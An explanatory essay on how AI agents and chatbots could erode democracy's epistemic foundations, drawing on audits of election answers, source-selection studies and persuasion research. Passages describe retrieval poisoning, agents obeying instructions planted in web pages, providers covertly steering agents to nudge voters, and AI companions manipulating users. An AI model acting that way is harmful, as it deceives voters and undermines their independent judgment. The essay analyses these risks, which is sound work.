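# How autonomous AI agents could undermine the epistemic foundations of democracy

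## What AI agents are and what democracy needs citizens to know

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, without instruction at each step. A chatbot answers within a conversation and, apart from searching the web, takes no action outside it. People use both to learn about politics, and agents can also write letters, fill in forms and post comments for them. Philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about what this will do to democracy. Much of their worry is *epistemic* (about knowledge, evidence and belief). It concerns what citizens know, how they come to believe it, and whether they have good reason to trust the institutions that inform them.

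Most agents today are built around a large language model, the same kind of program that writes a chatbot's replies. By itself, such a model only turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by adding software that lets it read web pages and files, click and type, run code, and keep notes on its plan. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a summary by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert of a 2025 expert symposium at Oxford, distinguishes generative AI, which creates content, from agents, which act. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that could make online purchases and update social media accounts. The summary treats agency as a matter of degree, ranging from very simple agents such as thermostats to sophisticated ones such as self-driving cars. A system is more of an agent the more independently it acts, the more it can affect, the more complicated its goals are, and the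 more kinds of task it can handle. A chatbot that runs a dozen searches before it answers is therefore already an agent to some degree.

Every agent has a principal, the person or group it acts for, and a provider, the company that builds or runs it and can change its instructions. Their interests mostly coincide, since providers want satisfied customers, but a principal has few ways to tell when they don't. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studies the behavioural effects of AI, made a similar point in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He said that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, so outsiders struggle to know which biases shape the answers.

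### One task from start to finish

Suppose a voter tells an agent: "Find out what Measure B would do, and write to my council member about it." Measure B is an invented proposal to raise the local sales tax by half a cent and spend the money on buses. The work might go like this:

1. The agent searches. It turns the request into queries, and the wording already matters, because "Measure B tax increase" and "Measure B bus service" bring up different pages.
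2. It selects. Out of sixty results it opens six. The county's fiscal analysis, a ninety-page PDF, may or may not be among them.
3. It condenses. Six documents become two paragraphs. A cost estimate with a wide range becomes one number, and an opponent's main objection shrinks to half a sentence.
4. It frames. The summary can open with the cost to a household or with the number of new routes, and both openings are accurate.
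5. It acts. The agent looks up the council member, writes a letter in the voter's name and submits it through the council's web form.

*Information mediation* is selecting, condensing and framing sources on a person's behalf, so that the person sees the result and not the sources. A chatbot with web search can do this and can also draft a voter's letter, but the voter still has to copy, sign and send it, which gives them at least one occasion to read it and object. An agent can send the letter itself, so the voter loses that occasion unless the provider has built in a request for approval. Participants at the Oxford symposium pointed out that a rigid rule requiring human approval for everything defeats much of the purpose of having an agent, which gives providers a reason to keep such requests rare.

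The voter in this example never said whether they support Measure B. The agent could ask, infer a position from earlier conversations, or carry over whatever slant its own summary had. In the last case, the agent's choice of framing becomes political speech that the council member counts as a constituent's view.

Most real cases so far involve chatbots that answer questions rather than agents that act. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, described his principles (he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement) and asked about immigration in the Senate race. ChatGPT described Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record in detail but wrote much less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, explaining that less detailed material about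 Anderson was publicly available. That is probably the right way to handle limited evidence, but it gives more space to the candidate with the longer public record. Johnson could see this only because ChatGPT disclosed it.

ChatGPT also wrote that it shouldn't tell Johnson how to vote. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, went further in a case described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Los Angeles voter wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary, so she asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides and then recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. How far a chatbot goes toward recommending a candidate therefore varies with the product and with how the voter asks.

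### Autonomy over a task and autonomy over a role

Philosophers who write about agents distinguish *task autonomy* from *role autonomy*. Task autonomy is the ability to complete a particular task without direct human instruction or oversight. Role autonomy is the ability to fill a whole position that a person would otherwise hold, which includes deciding what needs doing. The Measure B agent has plenty of task autonomy but almost no role autonomy, since the voter picked both the measure and the recipient. An agent told to "look after my interests at city hall" has more role autonomy. It reads the agendas, works out which items deserve attention and sends letters the voter never thought to request. The boundary is blurry, but it matters because deciding what to care about is a large part of political judgment.

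Much of the philosophical work assumes agents that perform as well as a competent or expert person, with substantial task autonomy and limited role autonomy. It uses *anticipatory ethics*, which identifies the features of a technology that make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the society that will receive it, while people can still change the design. This is more modest than forecasting because it doesn't require estimating the technology's overall effect. It can still go wrong when writers overlook what else is happening in a country. In the early days of generative AI, many people predicted that synthetic content would bring down democracies. By 2025, it was hard to show that it had mattered much compared with economic discontent and elected leaders who dismantled checks on their own power.

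*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, applies this method to knowledge. It defines an *epistemic AI agent* as one that pursues epistemic goals autonomously, without sustained human input, and actively shapes the epistemic environment outside itself. Epistemic goals are aims such as acquiring information, understanding something or avoiding error. The definition deliberately leaves aside whether an AI system can hold justified beliefs, which philosophers still dispute. On this view, the system's effect on people and other agents is what matters for ethics and safety.

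The Measure B agent meets the condition about goals while it researches. It meets the condition about shaping the environment when the letter arrives, or arguably earlier, when the voter reads the summary and believes it. Marchal and colleagues also consider agents in larger roles, as journalists, forecasters, archivists that reorganise what people can find, companions and influencers. They imagine someone giving an influencer agent a worldview and then leaving it to hold thousands of personal conversations without further oversight. The definition is broad, and the words "sustained" and "actively" leave room for argument about whether a chatbot with search counts as an agent.

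### Three foundations

Democracy relies on citizens' access to reliable information, their epistemic agency, and warranted trust between citizens and institutions. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues distinguish epistemic effects, such as harm to these conditions, from material effects, such as attacks on the systems used to run elections, and foundational effects, such as a loss of human accountability. They add that epistemic damage can contribute to foundational damage.

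Access to reliable information means that a voter who wants to know what Measure B costs can find out, with reasonable effort, from sources that tend to be right. Nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and officials. Marchal and colleagues, following a long tradition in philosophy, call this epistemic dependence. A citizen who works everything out alone is therefore the wrong standard for judging agents.

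*Epistemic agency* is a person's capacity to form, hold and revise beliefs through their own judgment. One argument in political epistemology, the field that studies knowledge in politics, is that political agency depends on this capacity, even if people's beliefs turn out true without it. Citizens have to acquire political knowledge to vote and deliberate. If they lose the capacity to form and revise political beliefs, they lose part of what makes a vote their own act. Threats to epistemic agency include fake news, targeted manipulation, epistemic bubbles (in which people meet only views like their own) and a habit of treating statistical output as the default form of knowledge. People who acquire that habit may come to distrust their own ability to judge.

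Voters have always borrowed opinions from parties, unions and newspapers, so it seems wrong to count all reliance on others as a loss. But a party's endorsement is public, so opponents can attack it and a voter who dislikes it can look at another party's. An agent's summary reaches one person in private. Whether that person can still question it and change their mind depends on how the agent works and on what they do with the answer.

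Trust is *warranted* when it follows how trustworthy the other party is. High trust in an unreliable agency and low trust in a reliable one are both failures. Trust and trustworthiness can diverge widely, as a recent example from the United States shows. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government fell by 30 points between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Republicans rose by 22 points. The agencies may have changed in those two years, but they cannot have become both much less and much more reliable. Officials also need warranted trust in citizens. The council member, for example, needs grounds for believing that a letter about Measure B expresses what a constituent thinks.

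### What would count as damage

Political theorists disagree about why democracy is worth having. Some value it for its results, arguing that a large public pools scattered knowledge and, under the right conditions, decides better than a few rulers would. Others value it as fair participation, arguing that people who must live under a rule should have an equal say in making it, and that taking part has worth whatever the outcome. Many combine the two views.

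If thousands of summaries of Measure B contain the same wrong cost figure, both camps see damage, one because the public may choose badly and the other because each misled voter has less control over their own vote. They disagree if the measure is a good one and the summaries are accurate, yet a provider has tuned its agent to nudge every user towards a yes. Someone who cares only about results then has little to complain about, at least this time, but someone who cares about fair participation objects because the provider has had more say than any citizen.

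If paying customers get better agents than everyone else, the average voter's knowledge might improve while some citizens still have a stronger voice than others. In a March 2026 survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026), 4% of US adults paid for their own ChatGPT subscription and 85% had no subscription.

In either camp's view, damage can occur without changing who wins an election. A changed result would also be a poor test of damage, because many things affect election results, votes are hard to change, and a tool that helps one side this year usually helps its opponents by the next.

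### The argument in four premises

The case that agents weaken these foundations runs as follows:

1. Citizens hand information tasks and political expression to agents.
2. Agents err, or others can steer them, in systematic ways.
3. Citizens and institutions cannot readily notice and correct this.
4. The effects add up across people instead of cancelling out.

Therefore the foundations weaken.

The argument depends on all four. If citizens don't delegate, an agent's faults harm few of them. Errors have to be systematic because unrelated mistakes wouldn't push voters in any particular direction. There is some evidence of a pattern. Across nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers about elections, the States United Democracy Center found that the systems directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Even a systematic error does limited harm if a journalist or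 an election office spots it within a day. And an error that many people notice too late may still cancel out if different agents lean in different directions.

The claim that agents weaken these foundations also rests on an unstated assumption about what agents replace. In the AP-NORC poll, social media was the most common daily source of information about the government, used by 42% of adults, although only 12% placed much trust in it. Somebody who replaces a social media feed with a fairly accurate agent may well end up better informed. Summerfield and colleagues match each danger with an opportunity, such as balanced information for voters, automated fact-checking or help in finding common ground. Simon and colleagues call the evidence about effects on democratic life "limited and mixed". The claim therefore has to be that agents leave the foundations weaker than the sources people would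 otherwise use, which is harder to show than that agents make mistakes.

### How many people use these systems

Far more people encounter AI in search engines than in chatbots, and far fewer encounter agents than either. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center that 77% of US adults come across AI search summaries at least sometimes. In an earlier Pew survey of 5,119 adults, from February 2026, 60% said they read them.

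That earlier survey, described in full in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also found that about half of US adults used chatbots. Roughly a quarter used them daily, about four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. In August, Pew asked how often people got news from chatbots. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before, while 65% never did and 1% named chatbots as their preferred source. Internationally, weekly use for news also rose, from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). It was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest.

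Fewer people use AI chatbots for political information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults were doing so in mid-October, weeks before the midterms. In the AP-NORC poll, 11% got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, up from 6% in 2024. Only 4% would turn to a chatbot first to check a piece of election news, while 37% would start with an internet search. Many searchers now see AI summaries, so some of that 37% will also read AI output. Small shares can also grow quickly. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 4% of US voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29% did by 2004.

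People who use a chatbot for news don't necessarily delegate to it, since they can still read the sources. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original. This suggests that probably about half of chatbot news users usually stop at the answer, and the share could be higher because people tend to overstate how often they click through. A third of chatbot news users ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is, which delegates some of the judgment as well as the search.

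The best figure for agents is much lower. In a March 2026 survey, Ipsos found that about half of US adults had used an AI service in the past week. Among those users, 75% had at some time typed a question or prompt, 48% had had the AI search the web, and 9% had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That last group is between 4% and 5% of all adults, leaving out anyone who had used an agent before but no AI that week. Use has probably grown since, but the question covered any kind of autonomous task, so the share who had used an agent for anything political was presumably smaller. The premise about delegation therefore has decent support for finding information, which citizens do mostly through search engines and chatbots, but very little yet for having agents speak for them.

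## How agents decide which political information reaches a citizen

People who delegate political tasks to AI mostly delegate the search for information, so search is the natural place to start testing the second premise, that agents systematically err or can be systematically steered by others. An AI system can leave out something a voter needed, state something false, tone down what a party said, sound more certain than the evidence allows, or repeat content from a planted page. These failures arise at different stages of producing an answer, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

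### From question to answer

A system that searches before it answers draws on two sources of information. One is what the model learned in training, which stops at a cutoff date and which no one can look through page by page. The other is text the system fetches while it works. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. A ranking step orders the search results, and passages from the top few go into the model's input along with the question. The model then writes an answer from both sources. Citations show some of what the system fetched, but not which sentences came from training or which pages the ranking left out.

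In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models questions about voting in ten US states. They collected 2,400 answers in English and Spanish in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation. Their examples show how each step can go wrong.

A system may answer a voter's question without searching for information. When an answer to an ordinary voter question cited no source, probably because the model ran no search, it was complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish.

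The answer also depends on how the question is worded. Utah's mail ballots ask for four identification digits, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them if they verify the voter's signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature fallback. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the fallback. A voter who didn't already know to ask about the rule would therefore probably not have learned about the fallback.

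Retrieval can return outdated pages. Arizona voters whose signatures don't match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix them, but five of the six models gave the deadline from an earlier law, five business days. Because nearly every model made the same mistake, the most likely cause is that current pages are hard to find, as de la Fuente and colleagues conclude. In Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30% to 83% depending on the model, so accuracy there probably depended more on the models themselves than on how easy current pages were to find.

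When models condense information, they mostly err by leaving things out. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 16% got the main point right but omitted something that could cause a voter problems, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. Another 6% were outdated and 6% were plainly wrong. The models also often worded their answers with unwarranted certainty, giving no qualification when the truth depended on the voter's circumstances or had recently changed.

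### How models handle weak evidence

When a live answer is wrong, auditors can't easily tell whether the agent found a bad page or misread a good one. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, separated the two by replacing the search with evidence they supplied themselves and then damaged in controlled ways.

Peters and colleagues drew their material from two voting advice applications, the German *Wahl-O-Mat* and the Dutch *StemWijzer*, which are questionnaires that match voters to parties. Before an election, each party tells these services whether it agrees with a list of policy statements and why. The researchers took the explanations of seven German and eight Dutch parties from the 2025 national elections and had a language model rewrite them to a standard length. They then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash under six conditions, asking each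 model where a party stood on a statement.

| Evidence the model received | Average score, German election |
|---|---|
| Clear: a passage giving the party's position | 97% |
| Noisy: the same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| Counterfactual: the position of the ideologically farthest party, in place of the real one | within 1 point of 97% |
| Absent: no relevant passage | 86% |
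| Vague: a passage that leaves the position unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory: the real passage plus a conflicting one from another party | 80% |

The score averages three qualities. *Faithfulness* means representing the evidence without inventing, distorting or omitting anything. *Impartiality* means adding no praise, blame or loaded language, and not softening the party's own words. *Epistemic calibration* means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports. Three smaller models from other families judged each answer through yes-or-no questions, and the majority verdict counted. The overall index is the geometric mean across conditions, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average (for scores of 100 and 64, the geometric mean is 80 and the average is 82). Claude reached 91.8%, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%.

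When given no evidence, GPT always declined to answer, which earned it a perfect score. Claude and Qwen nearly always noted that the evidence was missing, but often went on to answer from their training. Of these answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Readers can't tell which answers are wrong, and the share of wrong answers will probably grow as parties change their positions after a model's cutoff date.

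The models handled vague and contradictory evidence less well, often failing to warn the reader about it. When the evidence was vague, they said so in only 61% of answers, and in about a quarter they added claims that the passage didn't support. When two passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT and Qwen frequently presented the first as the party's view, while Claude mentioned both without fully covering either. The models didn't favour the first passage in the Dutch test. In the German test, that passage tended to match the party's real position, so the models may have been favouring whatever agreed with their training.

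Two further tests changed details that should not matter. In one, Peters and colleagues replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A". GPT then kept more of the German parties' strong language, improving most for the far-right AfD and least for the centre-left SPD. The evidence was otherwise the same, so the names must have caused part of the softening. When the evidence was vague, hiding the names also made answers slightly more faithful and better calibrated for most parties, which suggests that the models had been filling gaps with their associations with the party's name. The exception was BSW, a newer party, whose scores fell under GPT and Qwen.

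In the output-language test, the models had to answer in English while the evidence stayed in German or Dutch. This substantially narrowed the differences between German parties in how much the models softened their language, but changed little else. In the Dutch data, softening shifted only in this test, and the shift was half as strong as in the German data. The output language can therefore affect how evenly a model treats parties, at least in tone.

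When the evidence was clear, the gaps between parties were small, with German parties scoring between 94% and 99%. The gaps were largest when evidence was missing. The worst was for the left-wing Die Linke, which scored 28 points below the other parties under Qwen.

The findings about softening are the least reliable. No human checked the judges' verdicts, and the judges agreed least on this question. The standardising step had also made the parties' text longer and more intense, so some of the "softening" may only have reversed that change. The drop in scores under contradictory evidence seems more reliable, because the Dutch test produced the same ranking of conditions, though with higher scores overall. Live search could well produce lower scores than either test, because it can return vague, contradictory and irrelevant pages at once.

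### Which sources the systems choose

The researchers chose the evidence in Polistemics, but the system chooses it in ordinary use. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) examined those choices in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*. Every day for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. They also ran the same topics through Google News.

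Google News showed about 20 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o-Mini showed about 11, Claude 13 and Gemini 15, though the difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links in total as Google News (1,657 against 1,677), but its links came from 127 websites, while Google News's came from 291.

The systems also leaned in different directions, judging by ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades outlets on politics and accuracy. GPT-4o-Mini favoured more factual and more right-leaning sources than Google News did. Claude favoured institutions and civil society groups and slightly increased the share of right-leaning outlets, while Gemini leaned modestly left. GPT-4o-Mini's list gave readers fewer but more reliable outlets, and whether that is a loss depends on how much one values variety of viewpoint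 for its own sake. All three models are also much less advanced than those people use now.

How often a model cites official sources is a poor predictor of its accuracy. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue audit, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on ordinary voter questions and only 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, yet these were the two most accurate models. The audit also found some signs that companies' models favour their own platforms. When Meta's Muse Spark was asked leading questions built around false or disputed claims, a fifth of its citations went to social media, and 99% of those were to Facebook or Instagram, which Meta owns. Gemini cited social media much less often, but 77% of those citations were to YouTube, which Google owns. Grok, however, never linked to X, its sister platform. On ordinary voter questions, Muse Spark's answers were wrong about as often when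 they cited social media as when they did not.

A provider can also change the format of its answers. During the tests for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), Google's AI results for election questions began to change from written summaries of about 225 words to lists of links. The summaries had mentioned the state's official election site in 55.6% of cases, while the lists never recommended it. The lists contained more links, 9.6 on average instead of 3.7, but gave voters less help in choosing among them. Someone worried about epistemic agency might welcome leaving that choice to citizens, but it might not suit a voter who has to register within days.

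### Planted pages and careless ones

*Poisoning* means placing material where it will shape an AI system's output, either in training data or on pages the system may retrieve later. It is most likely to work in a *data void*, a topic with little reliable information, because a planted page has few competitors there.

The counterfactual condition in Polistemics shows why this is hard to prevent. When the sources gave the wrong party's position, the models reported it almost as faithfully as the right one. This counts as a success on the benchmark, where the task was to represent the evidence, but in a live system the same behaviour would pass a planted page's claims on to the voter. A model that overrode its sources whenever they conflicted with its training would resist planted pages better, but it would also reject news of recent changes in the law.

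The evidence that poisoning has affected chatbots' election answers is weak so far. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of it in the sources the six models cited, and the models refuted 91% of the leading questions in English. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. However, these tests used claims that had attracted attention, and fact-checkers had already written about many of them. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. None of these audits included a much harder test, such as a false story about Measure B, which perhaps one local reporter covers.

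Errors from carelessly written web pages are better documented. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district, and traces the mistake to a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who called himself "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT cited him and has since corrected the page. No one meant to deceive anyone, but one AI system cited an error in material that another had helped write.

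### How accurate the answers were before the midterms

In early 2024, expert testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of chatbots' election answers inaccurate. One model described how to vote by text message in California, though no US state allows voting by text. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but error rates from 2026 range from zero to more than a third.

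States United's error rates are at the bottom of that range. In late 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, and a few months later the researchers found none in 402 answers. They asked routine questions about three states and counted only statements they could show to be false, so a list that left out half the candidates would not count as an error. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, largely because of Arizona, where at least nine people were running.

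The Institute for Strategic Dialogue audit found outdated or inaccurate information in 12% of its English answers, and it deliberately chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, gives a similar figure from October, from a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In that study, 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude answered one in three voting questions wrong, and ChatGPT one in ten.

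*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study by the evaluation company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers. The share of false claims could be lower, because a long answer is counted even if only one of its claims is wrong.

In a harder test for The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and received more than 3,000. The chatbots didn't name the congressional district in 48% of the guides. In 22% of the rest, they named the wrong one and so told people to consider candidates they couldn't vote for. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, mainly because they usually didn't name one. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for the nonprofit Democracy Works to supply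 verified voting information, but significant errors remained.

These errors follow several patterns. Answers tend to rely on old rules and dates, and some leave out candidates in crowded or fast-changing races. Spanish speakers also get worse answers. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue audit, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with only 55% of Spanish ones. Most of the errors don't obviously favour a party. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that an MIT team studying this variation thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy. The second premise therefore has good support for errors about procedures and weaker support for partisan slant.

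None of these tests followed an agent that browses the web on its own. Minici and colleagues call their systems agents, but they tested models with a search function. A browsing agent could do better than a chatbot because it can open the county's PDF, compare two pages that disagree and look for a third, but it could also do worse because an early mistake affects every later step. If each of ten steps kept the relevant facts intact 97% of the time and the agent never corrected itself, the facts would survive all ten steps only about 74% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure could be much higher. Agents also face a danger from planted pages, since a model can mistake text on a page for an instruction. This is more serious when the system can send letters as well as write answers.

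### Better than the alternatives?

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tools should be compared with what voters would realistically do otherwise, since most won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but AI tools have since become more accurate. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search was never perfectly neutral or useful either. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that conversational AI increases political knowledge about as much as people's own searches do.

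A chatbot is probably better than a social media feed for looking up facts, but a moderate error rate does more harm in a tool that people consult to settle disputes. Few people use a feed that way, but the newsletter Anchor Change reports a poll in which 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

The case for AI looks strongest when people would otherwise have hardly any information. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested this with survey answers that 6,022 people gave after voting in Germany's 2025 election. Respondents gave their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy on scales from 1 to 11, and rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received only these answers and recommended a party for each person.

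They measured the match between a voter and a party, which political scientists call *congruence*, as

congruence = −Σ (importance × distance between voter and party),

added up over the three issues, with the parties' positions taken from a survey of experts. Zero is a perfect match. Suppose a voter stands at 8 on immigration with importance 5, and at 4 on taxes with importance 2. A party at 7 and 8 scores −(5×1 + 2×4) = −13, and a party at 4 and 4 scores −(5×4 + 2×0) = −20. The first party is the better match on these two issues, even though it is far from the voter on taxes.

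For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party that matched them better than the one they had chosen. For more than a third it recommended the same party, and for about 12% a worse match. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. Traditional voting advice applications tend to miss both groups, since their users are mostly young, well educated and already interested in politics.

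Gemini's recommendations also had a pattern that the voters' stated views don't explain. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, while the same formula applied directly to the experts' positions recommended it to about 20%, and 15% had voted for the party. Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of the left-right divide, so Gemini might recommend the AfD to a voter whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, but they can't establish the cause. Critics of the *Wahl-O-Mat* can examine its published method and object to a particular step, which they can't do with Gemini.

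The study's measure also favors any adviser that works from policy positions. Someone who votes for a competent candidate, or to keep another party out of government, counts as mismatched if a different party is closer on three issues. Because the formula defines the best possible match, Gemini could at best equal it, and it did worse for 32% of voters. The result therefore supports using a matching tool more clearly than it supports using a chatbot as one.

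Atkinson and Saproza count it as an advantage that voters wouldn't need to learn the parties' positions. Those who value democracy for its results should agree, provided the recommendations are sound. But for those who value citizens' own judgment, it is a drawback, because voters get a better-matched party without becoming any better at noticing when the match is wrong.

### If one company's agent becomes the main route

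Today a platform decides what people see only while they are using it. An agent that handled someone's news, searches, email and purchases would stand between them and nearly everything online. If a handful of large companies supplied those agents, their choices about ranking and sources would affect what people see across all these activities, and a provider that wanted to steer its users' opinions would be unusually well placed to do so. Muse Spark's citations of Facebook and Instagram are a mild example of how an owner's other businesses might influence what an agent shows.

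Agents pose a more immediate problem for news publishers, which earn money from advertising and subscriptions that usually start with a visit to their site. An agent that reads an article and passes on two sentences uses the reporting without sending the reader to the publisher. Simon and colleagues describe AI as a significant threat to news organisations whose finances are already precarious. It is hard to establish how much of the damage comes from AI, because newspapers were losing income long before chatbots existed. If the lost income leads to less local reporting, however, agents will have less to retrieve, and data voids will grow. For similar reasons, De la Fuente and colleagues expect that civic matters less prominent than elections may be more open to poisoning and misrepresentation.

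The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Agentic Information Future* research programme is studying whether technical standards and payment systems could help original sources survive alongside agents. Competition could also help, if citizens can tell which agent is better and can leave a bad one. Public audits help citizens compare agents by revealing differences that an individual voter would struggle to notice. In English, for example, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Muse Spark 61%. Leaving an agent is harder once it holds years of a person's history and preferences, unless the law or a common standard lets people take that data with them.

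A more ambitious answer is an agent that works only for its user. It could filter a social media feed by the user's own criteria instead of the platform's, compare a summary with the original documents, or warn the user when another system is trying to influence them. Such agents are technically plausible because many companies sell access to capable models and others release them openly. Their funding is less certain, since few people now pay for a chatbot. An agent built on another company's model also inherits that model's gaps and tendencies. Finally, these agents need access to the platforms they filter. Platform owners have commercial reasons to refuse, so the agents may depend on laws that require platforms to give them access.

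## How far an agent can change its user's political views

A voter who reads an agent's summary of a ballot measure may change their opinion of it. People should change their minds when they learn something, so the change alone doesn't show that the agent did harm. That depends on how the agent changed the voter's mind and whether anyone had told it which side to favor.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

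An agent *informs* a voter when it supplies material they can use whatever their political leaning. It *persuades* when it argues for a particular conclusion with reasons the voter can examine and reject. It *manipulates* when it promotes a conclusion by bypassing the voter's judgment, for instance by lying, hiding its purpose or playing on their affection. A rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would last if the voter found out about it.

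The line between informing and persuading is hard to draw because an agent chooses which facts to include. Suppose a summary of Measure B contains six true statements about the new bus routes and omits the cost. If the voter had asked only about buses, the agent has informed them. If the provider had told the agent to avoid the subject of cost, the agent has presented one side of an argument with the same six statements. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by reading that one answer, although someone who compared hundreds of answers might.

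The line between persuasion and manipulation is even harder to draw. Suppose an assistant has a hidden instruction to support the measure, and follows it using only true and relevant arguments. The voter can weigh each argument on its merits, but can't discount it as they would a campaigner's, because they don't know the assistant is campaigning. How wrong this is depends partly on how much of the effect comes from the concealment, which experiments can help measure. The experiments cover two kinds of persuasion. *Overt persuasion* is a conversation devoted to changing someone's view, while *stealth persuasion* is adding arguments to ordinary use without announcing it.

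### Why a relationship might work better than a message

People have often overestimated how much new media can influence minds. Radio, television, personal computers and the internet all prompted fears of brainwashing or addiction. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed it could steer voters with targeted messages, but this now looks like marketing exaggeration. A realistic estimate, given in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), is that political advertising in general shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

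Some philosophers think AI companions, which are chatbots or agents that people use for company more than for tasks, could break this pattern. They argue that earlier persuasive technologies rarely worked because they sent messages in one direction, while people learn what to believe largely from those they trust. People give a friend's claim more weight than a stranger's, and they may adopt an admired friend's opinion partly to please them. A manipulator who could build that kind of bond would have much more influence than an advertiser. This has always been hard to do because a person must spend weeks or months winning over each target, with no guarantee of success, but an AI system can do the same work very cheaply.

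This could happen in three ways. An operator might strike up a friendship online, leave an AI system to continue it under the operator's name, and step back in only at decisive moments. An AI system might pose as a person and run the whole relationship without supervision. Or someone might knowingly befriend an AI companion, and the company behind it might later be sold to an owner who quietly changes the companion's instructions. The third seems the most troubling, because nobody has to lie about what the companion is and nothing obvious prompts the user to reconsider their trust in it.

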